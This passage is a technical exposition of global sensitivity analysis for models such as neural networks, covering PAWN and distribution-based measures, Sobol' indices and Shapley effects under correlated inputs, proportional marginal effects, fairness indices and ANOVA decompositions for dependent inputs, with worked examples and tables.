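1. Sort the rows by input i and divide them into cells with equal numbers of rows.
2. Find the distribution of the output within each cell.
3. Measure its distance from the distribution of the output over all rows.
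4. Average the distances over the cells.

The same rows can be used to estimate every measure for every input, so the number of model runs does not grow with the number of inputs, unlike with total Sobol' indices. One of the models on which Plischke and Borgonovo tested their estimators had 30,000 inputs, and the task was to find the ten most important. After the model runs, the computation is mostly sorting. Some other dependence measures, such as the kernel-based Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, require comparing every pair of rows, and in one of Plischke and Borgonovo's experiments memory limits restricted those measures to about 7,000 rows.

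The analyst does have to choose the number of cells. Borgonovo and colleagues show the consequences with an example that has exact answers. Two inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if their sum is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Overall, each label has a probability of ½. Given X₁ = x, the probability of label 1 is x. They use three distances between the two sets of label probabilities:

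| Distance | Value at X₁ = x | Average over x |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | \|1 − 2x\| | 1/2 |
| Sum of squared differences | 2(x − ½)² | 1/6 |
| Largest difference minus smallest (Kuiper) | \|1 − 2x\| | 1/2 |

With 10,000 samples, the estimates were stable for 20 to 900 cells. Fewer cells made them too low, because wide cells mix rows with different distributions. With a single cell, the "conditional" distribution is the overall distribution, so the score is zero. More than 900 cells made the estimates too high, because each cell contained so few rows that its distribution differed from the overall one by chance. If every cell contains one row, the estimated distribution puts all the probability on one label, and the three averages become 1, ½ and 1, even for an input unrelated to the label.

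The upper end of that range may be too high for ordinary data. Borgonovo and colleagues generated their inputs with a quasi-random sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random sampling does. With random rows, 900 cells would have about 11 rows each, and the expected value of the first estimate would be about 0.55 rather than 0.5. Plischke and Borgonovo use at most 32 cells, with at least 64 rows in each. They warn that the choice matters most with fewer than 2,000 rows.

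An unused input scores exactly zero with the Jansen estimator, but not here, because of the upward bias. For a continuous output, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance caused by chance alone is a little under 0.87/√m in a cell of m rows, or about 0.04 with 400 rows and 0.21 with 16. One remedy is to add a column of random numbers to the table and see which inputs score clearly higher than that column.

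Delta is also difficult to estimate because it requires densities, which analysts usually obtain by smoothing the data. The result depends on the amount of smoothing and can be poor if the outputs span several orders of magnitude. Plischke and Borgonovo work from CDFs instead. Two densities cross where the gap between their CDFs reaches a peak or trough, so they calculate delta from the heights of these peaks and troughs, after removing most of the jitter with a moving average. If the densities cross no more than twice, as in the Y = X₁Z example, delta equals the Kuiper measure, so the analyst can compute that instead.

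### Several inputs at once

In principle, conditioning on two inputs together solves the problem with the product. X₁ and X₂ together determine the output, so the pair scores well above zero even though each input alone scores zero. But each added input splits the data into more cells, with fewer rows in each. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of 10,000 rows and 25 cells per input. Conditioning on one input leaves 400 rows per cell, while conditioning on two leaves 16 rows in each of 625 cells. A third input would create 15,625 cells, more than there are rows.

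The shortage depends on how many inputs one conditions on together, not on how many the network has. A table of 10,000 images can therefore give reasonable scores for each of 784 pixels separately, but not for a group of twenty pixels that form the edge of a shoe. This is a serious limitation for image networks, because a single pixel often means little without its neighbours.

### Rescaling the output

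Unlike Sobol' indices, the measures in this section have the same values for a two-class network's logit and its probability. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs stretches or compresses the horizontal axis of every CDF in the same way, so the vertical gaps between the CDFs don't change. Delta and mutual information are also unaffected. In the earlier example with the logit 3X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are +1 or −1, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score of X₂ is 0.25 for both the logit and the probability.

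There are two exceptions for classifiers. First, many logit values give the same predicted class, so this rescaling loses information, and the score of X₂ for the predicted class is zero. Second, with three or more classes, a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so it is not a rescaling of its own logit.

Invariance helps most when outputs range over several orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms often makes Sobol' indices easier to estimate, but it can change the ranking of the inputs, and the analyst must then decide which ranking to believe. One of Plischke and Borgonovo's test cases had an output with a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that its variance does not exist. The distribution measures are still defined for such an output, although Sobol' indices are not.

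However, the scores do not reflect the size of an effect. If the logit is 300X₁ + X₂ instead of 3X₁ + X₂, its four possible values stay in the same order, so X₁ still scores 0.5 and X₂ still scores 0.25, even though X₁ now moves the logit by 600 and X₂ moves it by only 2. An input can therefore have a substantial score even if the network relies on it only negligibly, so an auditor should check how far the input moves predictions before treating its score as important.

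### Labels without an order

A CDF requires outputs that can be put in order, and class labels usually have no natural order. Suppose that labels A, B and C each have a probability of ⅓ overall, but probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ for a given value of an input. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two CDFs, is 1/12 if the analyst lists the labels alphabetically and 1/6 if B comes first, even though the data are the same. Chatterjee's coefficient also depends on the order of the labels because it ranks the outputs.

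Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the label probabilities directly. In the example with two uniform inputs, the absolute differences sum to ⅓, the squared differences sum to 1/24, and the largest difference minus the smallest is ¼. None of these depends on the order of the labels. One can also score an input for a single class by treating the label as "B" or "not B". The measures work equally well on true labels and on predicted classes, and the *Xi-method* proposed by Borgonovo and colleagues compares the two.

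Squaring the differences gives more weight to a few large shifts than to many small ones, so an input that strongly affects one rare group may rank higher by squared difference than by absolute difference.

### How far PAWN depends on its settings

In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) examined how much PAWN's settings affect its results. They varied four settings at once: the number of model runs (200 to 2,000), the number of intervals (5 to 20), the random draw of outputs that represents the overall distribution, and the summary statistic (mean, median or maximum). For comparison, they varied the number of runs and the estimator for the total Sobol' index. They tested both indices on four mathematical functions, none of them a neural network.

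The hardest case was a function with 20 inputs, of which ten have no real influence and six, the authors say, act only through interactions. Across the settings, the PAWN scores of those six overlapped with those of the non-influential inputs by 75% to 95%. For total Sobol' indices, the overlap between influential and non-influential inputs was at most about 5%. Puy and colleagues also tried more favourable settings, with 2,500 to 4,000 runs and 15 to 20 intervals, and without using the maximum. The overlap disappeared for two of the simpler functions but was still 35% to 90% for the six interacting inputs.

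Sampling noise and PAWN's design both contribute to these figures. The ranges in the first test allow 10 to 400 rows per interval, so chance alone can give a non-influential input a score of over 0.25 under some settings and about 0.04 under others. This is consistent with the number of runs being the largest source of variation once the maximum was excluded, accounting for up to about 60%. More data reduces this noise. However, PAWN conditions on one input at a time, so an input that acts only through interactions may have a true score close to zero, and changing the settings cannot fix this. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the total index, unlike PAWN, is designed to capture interactions.

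PAWN's developers dispute the criticism. On the website of their software, SAFE Toolbox, they write that some of the paper's strong conclusions are "not completely supported by the experiments", and they have published their review of the manuscript along with code for a further analysis. Puy and colleagues do not recommend abandoning PAWN, and they see a role for such measures when outputs have long tails. They also confirm that PAWN scores converge in fewer runs than total Sobol' indices. But fast convergence is little help in finding unused inputs if the scores of inputs that matter converge to values close to zero.

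Combining variance-based and distribution-based measures may help. In *An effective strategy for combining variance- and distribution-based global sensitivity analysis*, Baroni and Francke (2020) test such a combination on four mathematical functions and a hydrological model. They report that it agreed with the standard Sobol' estimators, needed fewer runs, and measured interactions better when the output was skewed.

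### Scoring a single prediction

All the measures so far describe a whole population. De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, adapt delta to individual predictions. If a model predicts y* for a person whose input i has the value xᵢ*, the score is

δᵢ = f(y* | xᵢ = xᵢ*) − f(y*)

where f is the density of the model's predictions. A positive score means that predictions near y* are more common when the input has this value than they are overall. For a two-class model, the score is the change in the probability that the prediction exceeds the decision threshold.

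De Carlo and colleagues tested δ-XAI only on linear regressions, comparing it with Shapley values. In one test the model was 100X₁ + 50X₂ + 50X₃, with independent standard normal inputs, and the case being explained had values of 1, 2 and 2. Each input adds 100 to the prediction of 300, and the Shapley values were about equal. δ-XAI ranked X₂ and X₃ above X₁. They consider this an advantage, because 2 is an unusual value for these inputs and 1 is not.

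But the score gives little information about how an input moved the prediction. The formula gives X₁ a negative score in this test. Setting X₁ to 1 raises the average prediction by 100, but it also narrows the spread of predictions so much that a prediction of 300 becomes less likely (its density falls from 0.00016 to 0.00010). A doctor or applicant who took the negative sign to mean that X₁ had lowered the prediction would be wrong.

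The published algorithm also computes something different from the formula. The formula uses cases in which input i already equals xᵢ*, whereas the algorithm takes rows from the training data, overwrites input i with xᵢ* in every row, and runs the model on the altered rows. When De Carlo and colleagues added an unused input with a correlation of 0.99 to X₁, it scored zero, because overwriting a column that the model ignores cannot change any prediction. The loan network predicts high risk (above 0.2) for 80% of applicants in South, compared with 50% overall, so the formula gives living in South a score of +0.3. The algorithm changes every applicant's postcode to South, which leaves the predictions unchanged, so it gives a score of 0.

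## Correlated inputs: credit for unused inputs, none for used ones

The formulas for first-order and total Sobol' indices do not require independent inputs, so an analyst can apply them to the joint distribution of correlated data. But the ANOVA terms then overlap, and the indices no longer divide the output's variance into separate shares. They also become unreliable measures of what the network relies on, because it can ignore an input with a high score and use one that scores zero.

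### An unused input with a high score

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives the simplest example. Two standard normal inputs, X₁ and X₂, have correlation ρ. The model is f = X₁, so it ignores X₂. Suppose ρ is 0.8.

X₁ determines the output, so its first-order index is 1. Once X₂ is known, the average of X₁ is 0.8X₂, which has a variance of 0.64. X₂ therefore has a first-order index of 0.64, even though it does not appear in the formula.

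The total index of X₁ is 0.36, because X₁ still has a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 once X₂ is known. The total index of X₂ is 0, because the output doesn't vary once X₁ is known. X₁ is the only input the model uses, and its total index would be 1 if the inputs were sampled independently.

Measures that compare whole distributions have the same problem. Across all cases, the output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but among cases with X₂ = 2 its mean is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 0.6. On the rescaled Cramér-von Mises measure, which averages the squared gaps between CDFs, X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 0.42.

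Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, define a counterpart of this measure that works like a total index. It measures how much uncertainty remains about whether the output falls below a threshold once all the other inputs are known, averaged over thresholds. By this measure X₁ scores 0.58 and X₂ scores 0. The false credit for X₂ therefore comes from conditioning on X₂ alone, and it appears whether the measure uses variances or CDFs.

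### A used input with a score of zero

Suppose an applicant's bank balance X₁ consists of their own savings Z and money N that they hold for someone else. A second input, X₂, records the other person's money. In suitable units, Z and N are independent standard normal variables, and the network computes the applicant's own savings:

X₁ = Z + N, X₂ = N, f = X₁ − X₂ = Z

The network relies on X₂, because raising X₂ by 1 while holding X₁ fixed lowers the output by 1. But the output equals Z, which is independent of N, so X₂ has a first-order index of 0 and also scores 0 on every measure that compares whole distributions.

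Among applicants with a given X₂, X₁ also averages X₂, so the two cancel and the average output is X₂ − X₂ = 0. X₂ therefore scores zero because of correlation alone, without the interaction that made each input score zero in the earlier example of a product of two inputs.

The total index does detect X₂, giving it a value of 0.5. If only X₁ is known, the best guess is that half of the balance is the applicant's own, and Z still has a variance of ½ around that guess. X₁ has a first-order index of 0.5 and a total index of 1. Iooss and Prieur's general formulas for a weighted sum of two normal inputs give the same four values.

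If the label depends only on the applicant's savings, X₂ is a *suppressor variable*, an input unrelated to the label that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. This makes suppressors useful for testing explanation methods.

### What the gap between the two indices shows

When inputs are independent, a first-order index can never exceed the total index, so a first-order index that is larger than the total index shows that the inputs are dependent. The first-order index of Xᵢ includes everything one can learn about the output from Xᵢ, including what Xᵢ indicates about other inputs. The total index includes only the uncertainty about the output that remains once all the other inputs are known. Information that two inputs share therefore raises their first-order indices but not their total indices.

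An analyst who finds no first-order index above its total index cannot conclude that the inputs are independent. In the savings example, the inputs have a correlation of 0.71, but each first-order index is below its total index. Iooss and Prieur show that for the sum of two normal inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the same happens at any correlation between −0.8 and 0.

A total index can also hide reliance when another input carries nearly the same information. Suppose the network averages two standard normal inputs, f = (X₁ + X₂)/2. The function stays the same, but the indices depend heavily on the correlation:

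| Correlation | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If X₁ and X₂ are exact duplicates, knowing X₂ means knowing X₁, so no variance remains for X₁ to explain. The same happens whenever the other inputs together determine an input. For example, a category such as occupation is often encoded with one column per occupation, with a 1 in the applicant's column and 0 in the rest. Each column can be worked out from the others, so each has a total index of zero, however much the network uses it.

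Iooss and Prieur note that if an input has a total index of zero, the output can be written as a function of the other inputs alone. When inputs are dependent, this is guaranteed only for combinations of inputs that occur in the population. A total index of zero therefore shows that the network ignores the input if every combination of values is possible, as in the example with a correlation of 0.8, but not if the input duplicates another, because the two never vary separately in the population.

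### Shapley effects

Some researchers have responded by extending the ANOVA decomposition itself to dependent inputs. *Shapley effects*, which Art Owen proposed in 2014, avoid the need for a decomposition. They rest on the same idea as the Shapley values that divide up a single prediction, but they divide the output's variance across the whole population:

1. Put the inputs in some order and reveal them one at a time.
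2. After each step, compute the share of output variance that the known inputs explain: V(A) = Var(E[f | X_A]) / Var(f), where A is the set of known inputs.
3. Credit each input with the increase in V when it is revealed.
4. Average each input's credit over all possible orders.

In the example with f = X₁ and a correlation of 0.8, X₂ explains 0.64 of the variance if it is added first and nothing more if it is added second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32. X₁ explains all of the variance if it is added first and a further 0.36 if it is added second, so its Shapley effect is 0.68.

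Shapley effects are never negative and sum to 1, even when inputs are dependent. With independent inputs, each input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For the earlier function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, the Shapley effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

With two inputs, an input's Shapley effect is halfway between its first-order and total indices. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) explains the choice using linear regression, where some importance measures count shared variance twice, others leave it out, and one splits it equally. In the example, 0.36 of the variance belongs to X₁ alone and 0.64 is shared. First-order indices credit each input with the full 0.64, total indices credit neither with it, and Shapley effects credit each with half.

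This picture does not fit every case. In the savings example, the shared part would have to be −0.5, because the two inputs together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. The Shapley effects are still 0.75 and 0.25, so the suppressor gets a nonzero share. With three or more inputs, a Shapley effect can also exceed both Sobol' indices of the same input. Iooss and Prieur show this for X₁ + X₂X₃ when X₁ and X₃ are correlated. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, X₃ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.29.

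If an input's Shapley effect is exactly zero, both of its Sobol' indices are also zero, because they are among the increases that the Shapley effect averages. But when there are many inputs, an input can have a small Shapley effect and a large total index. For example, if the output is the product of 784 independent inputs that are each +1 or −1, every input has a total index of 1 but a Shapley effect of 0.0013.

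### "Shapley's joke" and proportional marginal effects

Since f = X₁ does not use X₂, a Shapley effect of 0.32 for X₂ is wrong as a measure of reliance. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "Shapley's joke". It also occurs in the loan population, where postcode has a Shapley effect of 0.18 for a network that uses only income. As the correlation between X₁ and X₂ approaches 1, their Shapley effects both approach 0.5 and no longer distinguish the used input from the unused one.

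The problem also affects yes-or-no outputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues computed Shapley effects for whether X₁ + 6X₂ + 4X₃ exceeds 16. A fourth input, correlated with X₂ but absent from the formula, received a larger share the stronger the correlation was. They warn against reading Shapley effects causally and advise analysts to make sure beforehand that the data contain no unused inputs. This advice is reasonable for a simulation with known equations, but it is little help when the purpose of the analysis is to find out which inputs a trained network uses.

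Herin and colleagues propose *proportional marginal effects* (PMEs) as an alternative. PMEs also average over orders, but they differ from Shapley effects in two ways. The value v of a group of inputs is now its total index, which is the share of variance that remains when every input outside the group is known. The orders also have unequal weights. As an order adds inputs one at a time, it builds up groups with values v₁, v₂, …, v_d, and its weight is proportional to

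1 / (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_d)

Orders that begin with low-value groups therefore get more weight. In the savings example, the value is 1 for X₁ alone, 0.5 for X₂ alone, and 1 for the pair. The order starting with X₂ gets twice the weight of the order starting with X₁, so their weights are ⅔ and ⅓. X₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its PME is ⅔ × 0.5 ≈ 0.33.

An unused input has a value of zero, which would make the weight of some orders infinite. Herin and colleagues avoid this by taking a limit that puts all the weight on orders that start with the unused inputs. The unused inputs add nothing in those orders, so their PMEs are exactly zero.

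| Measure | f = X₁, correlation 0.8: X₁ | f = X₁, correlation 0.8: X₂ | f = X₁ − X₂, savings example: X₁ | f = X₁ − X₂, savings example: X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cramér-von Mises, rescaled | 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

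For any weighted sum of two correlated normal inputs, the PMEs equal the Sobol' indices that independent sampling would give, because the correlation shrinks both total indices by the same factor. This isn't generally true with more inputs.

Herin and colleagues prove that PMEs are zero for unused inputs and positive for all others, provided that no input is a deterministic function of the rest. This condition matters because if X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the PME formula gives each 0.5, even if the model reads only X₁. The proof also treats an input as unused if one can write the output without it. A zero PME, like a zero total index, therefore describes the model's behavior only for combinations of inputs that occur.

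### Estimates from a fixed table

Shapley effects and PMEs both require the explained or remaining variance for every group of inputs. Ten inputs form 1,023 groups and can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, although analysts can compute Shapley effects using a random sample of the orders. For each group, they must also draw some inputs from their distribution given the others. If they have only a table of data, they commonly use the rows with the most similar values instead.

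This substitute can produce large errors, as one of Herin and colleagues' tests appears to show. They simulated a robot arm with four segments, using the segments' lengths and angles as inputs and the distance from the arm's tip to its shoulder as the output. They estimated the scores from 2,000 rows, using six neighbours for each row. Changing the first angle rotates the whole arm around its shoulder, which leaves the distance unchanged, so the true PME of that angle is zero. Its estimated PME was 4.9%, higher than for two of the segment lengths, which do affect the distance. Herin and colleagues found it reassuring that no input scored zero, because every input enters the calculation.

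The likely reason is that neighbouring rows have similar but not identical values of the other inputs, so the output varies between them even if the input in question has no effect. PMEs did identify an unused input in another test, where Herin and colleagues knew the distribution of the inputs and could run the model on new draws.

Il Idrissi and colleagues' river flood model may have a similar problem. They estimated that the length of the river stretch accounts for about 12% of the variance in whether the river overflows, and they attribute shares like this to interactions. But the length varies by only 10 metres either side of 5,000, which changes the water depth by about 0.06%. The length is correlated only with the river's width, which also hardly varies. So the 12% is probably mostly estimation error. They used only two neighbours per row, and fewer than 1 in 200 rows were floods.

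### When an unused input deserves credit

Giving credit to X₂ is right if the aim is to learn about the data. Suppose X₁ is an expensive medical test, X₂ is a cheap one, and a model predicts risk from X₁ alone. The first-order index of 0.64 means knowing the cheap test's result would remove 64% of the variance in predicted risk. A hospital deciding which test to buy needs this figure and would be misled by the total index of zero. Herin and colleagues agree that credit due to correlation can be valuable when the aim is to rank inputs by importance, and recommend reporting Shapley effects and PMEs together. An input with a positive Shapley effect and a PME of zero matters only through its correlation with other inputs.

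Scientists may also not care which of two similar inputs a network used. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.99, the models f = X₁ and f = X₂ make almost the same predictions. The Shapley effects of X₁ and X₂ are also similar for both models, at 0.51 and 0.49 for the first and 0.49 and 0.51 for the second. The PMEs change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. Shapley effects therefore suit these scientists better, while PMEs suit an auditor.

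### A protected attribute the model never receives

Banks often leave protected attributes such as race out of a model's inputs, but other inputs may act as proxies for them. An auditor who knows each applicant's race can still add it to the data and score it like any other input. The total index for race will be zero however closely the predictions track race, because the inputs the network receives fully determine its prediction. A zero is therefore not evidence that the network treats racial groups alike.

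Bénesse and colleagues match common fairness criteria to sensitivity indices, which clarifies what each index can show. The table below applies their scheme to the loan population, treating district as the protected attribute. "Statistical parity" is another name for demographic parity.

| Criterion | Quantity that should be zero | Result for the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | First-order index of the attribute | Not met: the index is 0.36 |
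| Avoiding disparate treatment | Total index of the attribute | Met: the index is 0 |
| Equality of odds | Variation in average prediction between groups with the same true outcome | Not met: among people who default, the average prediction is 0.19 in North and 0.28 in South |
| Avoiding disparate mistreatment | First-order index of the attribute for the prediction error | Not met: the average squared error is 0.114 in North and 0.186 in South |

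Deleting the district column would not change the results, since the network already ignores it. Bénesse and colleagues give a similar example in which the prediction is twice an input X that has a correlation of 0.5 with a protected attribute. The attribute has a first-order index of 0.25 and a total index of 0, and their simulation estimated 0.24 and 0.00.

They write that avoiding disparate treatment captures every possible influence of the attribute, but their formula for it measures only the variance that remains once the other inputs are known, so it excludes any influence through proxies. The confusion may come from their notation, because they label the formula with a symbol they define elsewhere as a version of the total index that includes correlations.

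When the output is a score, a first-order index of zero doesn't guarantee statistical parity. It means that the groups have the same average score, but more members of one group could still fall above a cut-off if its scores are more spread out. Groups defined by two attributes can also differ even if each attribute alone has an index of zero, as in the earlier product example, so Bénesse and colleagues suggest computing a joint index for combinations of attributes.

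The savings example shows that a model can also achieve statistical parity by using a protected attribute. Suppose a test score X₁ is the sum of a person's skill Z and a bias N that depends on their group, and skill is independent of group. A model that subtracts the bias has a first-order index of zero for N, so it satisfies statistical parity. But it gives different predictions to people with the same test score, so N has a positive total index and the model fails the test for disparate treatment. The indices cannot determine whether the correction is fair, which is a legal and moral question.

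The same applies to proxies. Bénesse and colleagues discuss college admissions in which women and men apply to different departments, some more competitive than others. Gender is then associated with admission even if no department considers it. The first-order index measures the size of that association but does not show whether choice of department is a legitimate reason for it.

Bénesse and colleagues also scored the inputs in two real datasets, neither of which involved a neural network. On the first, Adult, which contains census-type records for 48,842 people, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age had the largest gap between the ordinary Cramér-von Mises score and the version that treats the other inputs as known. Sex also had a clear gap, and they conclude that removing the sex column would not be enough to make the predictions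 fair.

The second dataset covered 7,214 defendants with COMPAS risk scores. Every input, including age and the number of previous crimes, had a sensitivity of zero once the others were known. Bénesse and colleagues interpret this to mean that COMPAS does not rely on any single variable. They also report that sex and ethnicity were virtually unused, although race was associated with the score's errors. But COMPAS scores range from 1 to 10, and if every combination of inputs were possible, the sensitivities could all be zero only if the score were constant. The zeros must therefore come from inputs that largely determine one another or from estimation errors, so they cannot show which variables COMPAS uses.

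## ANOVA decompositions for dependent inputs

An ANOVA decomposition adapted to dependent inputs is more informative than a score such as a Shapley effect, because each of its terms is a function that an analyst can plot. Under certain conditions, every term involving an unused input is zero.

### What correlation breaks

The usual method computes each term from the average output given some of the inputs. For example, let f = 2X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation −0.8. The output variance is 4 + 1 − 3.2 = 1.8. Given X₁, the average of X₂ is −0.8X₁, so the average output is 1.2X₁. Given X₂, the average output is −1.6X₂ + X₂ = −0.6X₂. The interaction term is what remains after subtracting both averages from f, which is 0.8X₁ + 1.6X₂.

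The decomposition therefore gives an interaction term to a function that only adds its inputs. The term for X₂ slopes downward, although raising X₂ alone raises the output. The terms are also correlated, so their variances (1.44, 0.36 and 1.15) sum to 2.95 instead of the output's variance of 1.8.

With independent inputs, the recipe gives the only decomposition whose terms are all *orthogonal*, meaning that the average product of any two is zero. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the terms of its generalised version are all orthogonal only if the inputs are independent. With dependent inputs, one has to choose which properties to keep, and different choices split the same function differently.

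### Hooker's rule

The statistician Giles Hooker proposed in 2007 to keep orthogonality only between a term and the smaller terms nested inside it. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, restate his condition, called hierarchical orthogonality. For a term f_A that depends on a group of inputs A,

E[f_A(X_A) g(X_B)] = 0

for every function g of any smaller group B contained in A. With two inputs, this means that f₁ and f₂ each average to zero, and that f₁₂ averages to zero given either input. But f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other.

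For f = 2X₁ + X₂, the terms 2X₁, X₂ and 0 satisfy the rule and match the formula. For f = X₁, the terms are X₁, 0 and 0 for any correlation other than 1 or −1. X₂ therefore has a zero term even when it is correlated with X₁, whereas its first-order index would be 0.64 at a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the usual recipe would give X₂ a term of 0.8X₂ and add an "interaction" of −0.8X₂ that cancels it.

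These terms are harder to compute than the usual ones. Averaging the output given X₁ yields f₁ plus the average of f₂ given X₁, so one has to solve for the terms together. Enouen and Liu (2025) write in *INSTASHAP* that the computation required appears to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that full decompositions are rare beyond a few inputs. Practical methods adjust the terms repeatedly until the conditions nearly hold, and have mostly been limited to terms with two or three inputs.

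### Oblique projections

Il Idrissi and colleagues show when terms that follow Hooker's rule exist and are unique. Their argument is geometric. One can picture X₁ and X₂ as two arrows whose angle reflects their correlation. Uncorrelated inputs are at right angles, and a correlation of −0.8 corresponds to about 143 degrees. The usual method projects f perpendicularly onto each arrow, which gives 1.2X₁ and −0.6X₂. An *oblique projection* onto one arrow instead moves parallel to the other, which gives 2X₁ and X₂.

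Two conditions guarantee a unique answer:

1. *No perfect functional dependence.* Two groups of inputs may share exact information only through the inputs they have in common. No input can therefore be an exact function of the others.
2. *No degenerate statistical dependence.* For each pair of groups, one finds the highest correlation between any function of one group and any function of the other, after removing what their common inputs explain. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and the negatives of these correlations elsewhere must be positive definite, a standard requirement that rules out degenerate combinations.

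Il Idrissi and colleagues describe these conditions as mild. With two normal inputs, the second requires only a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, but it is stricter with more inputs. Three normal inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5 already violate it, because giving them equal weight in the matrix yields 3 − 6 × 0.5 = 0, and the result must be positive. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a unique decomposition may still exist in such cases.

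The first condition matters more for detecting unused inputs. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, one can write f = X₁ as X₁ alone, X₂ alone or half of each, and all three versions satisfy Hooker's rule. The same problem arises if X₂ = X₁², even though X₂ does not determine X₁. Adding X₂ − 1 to the X₂ term and subtracting X₁² − 1 from the X₁ term leaves the sum unchanged, so X₂ can have a non-zero term even though f does not use it.

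Even when both conditions hold, the terms are unique only under Hooker's rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that a different choice of non-orthogonal components could produce a different decomposition. They also leave open how to estimate the oblique projections from data. They work through only one case, a general function of two binary inputs, which they solve exactly with 13 equations in 13 unknowns.

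### Shares that can be negative

Since the terms can be correlated, their variances need not add up to the output variance. Their covariances with the output do. Il Idrissi and colleagues split each covariance into a *structural* part, the term's own variance, and a *correlative* part, its covariance with the other terms. Dividing by the output variance turns these into shares. For f = 2X₁ + X₂ they are:

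| | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 2X₁ | X₂ | f |
| Structural share | 2.22 | 0.56 | 2.78 |
| Correlative share | −0.89 | −0.89 | −1.78 |
| Covariance share | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

X₂ has a negative covariance share although the function uses it. When X₂ is high, X₁ tends to be low, and because X₁ has twice the weight, the output tends to be low too. The X₂ term usually offsets part of the effect of X₁, so removing it would raise the output variance from 1.8 to 4.

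The first-order index, total index, Shapley effect and proportional marginal effect all happen to give X₁ 0.8 and X₂ 0.2 here, so only the covariance share gives a negative value.

A covariance share can also be zero for an input the function uses. In the savings example, where the network subtracts someone else's money X₂ from a bank balance X₁, the term for X₂ is −X₂. This term has the same variance as the output, so its structural share is 1, but it is uncorrelated with the output, so its covariance share is 0. To assess reliance, it is therefore better to examine the terms or their structural shares, including interaction terms that contain the input.

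### A closed form for categories

Ferrere and colleagues give explicit formulas for inputs that are categories, such as district or occupation. The loan population illustrates them, since both of its inputs have two values. Their building block for an interaction is +1 or −1 divided by the probability of each combination:

| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| North | +1/0.4 = 2.5 | −1/0.1 = −10 |
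| South | −1/0.1 = −10 | +1/0.4 = 2.5 |

In North, 80% of applicants have a higher income, so this function averages 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 0 there. It also averages zero in South and within each income group. Dividing by the probabilities cancels the effect of the correlation, so the function satisfies Hooker's rule.

The full method has three steps:

1. Construct such functions for every group of inputs. An input with N categories needs N − 1 functions of its own.
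2. Calculate the average product of every pair of functions, and of each function with the network's output.
3. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weight of each function, then add up the weighted functions that belong to each group.

For the loan network, this gives a constant of 0.2, an income term of −0.1 or +0.1, and postcode and interaction terms of zero. The decomposition is unique because all four combinations of district and income occur. Postcode's first-order index was 0.36, although its term here is zero.

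An exact solution needs one equation for each possible combination of categories. Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 combinations, and thirteen yes-or-no inputs already give 8,192. For larger problems, they go through the candidate functions in a fixed order, starting with those of single inputs. They keep a function only if the earlier ones cannot reproduce it on the observed rows, and they stop at a chosen number of functions.

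This shortcut makes credit depend on the order of the columns. In one test by Ferrere and colleagues, the function is the sign of X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃, and X₃ always equals X₂. The procedure reaches X₂ first, so X₃ gets no term, although changing X₃ alone can change the output. If the columns were swapped, X₃ would get the credit instead. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data allow many equivalent decompositions and that choosing a meaningful one is an open problem.

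They also present the method as needing no assumptions about the distribution, but their proof of Hooker's rule sums over each input's categories separately, which is valid when every combination occurs. One of their own examples has two yes-or-no inputs that are never both "yes". The interaction function there equals +1 or −1 divided by the combination's probability, so each of the three possible combinations adds +1 or −1 to the function's average. That average is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of zero. This small example doesn't need the interaction function, because simpler functions can reproduce any output. Larger tables with missing combinations may need such functions, and the resulting interaction terms can then break Hooker's rule.

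### Choosing interactions under correlation

An additive model is a sum of terms that each involve one or a few inputs, and analysts who fit one must decide which interactions to include. When the inputs are independent, leaving out a term raises the minimum squared error by exactly that term's variance, so analysts can keep the terms with the largest Sobol' indices.

Enouen and Liu show that this guide fails under correlation. Their example is f = X₁ + X₁X₂, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. They use the usual recipe rather than Hooker's rule and calculate each term's covariance with the output:

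| Term | Covariance with the output | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 + 2ρ² | 2.28 |
| X₂ | 3ρ² | 1.92 |
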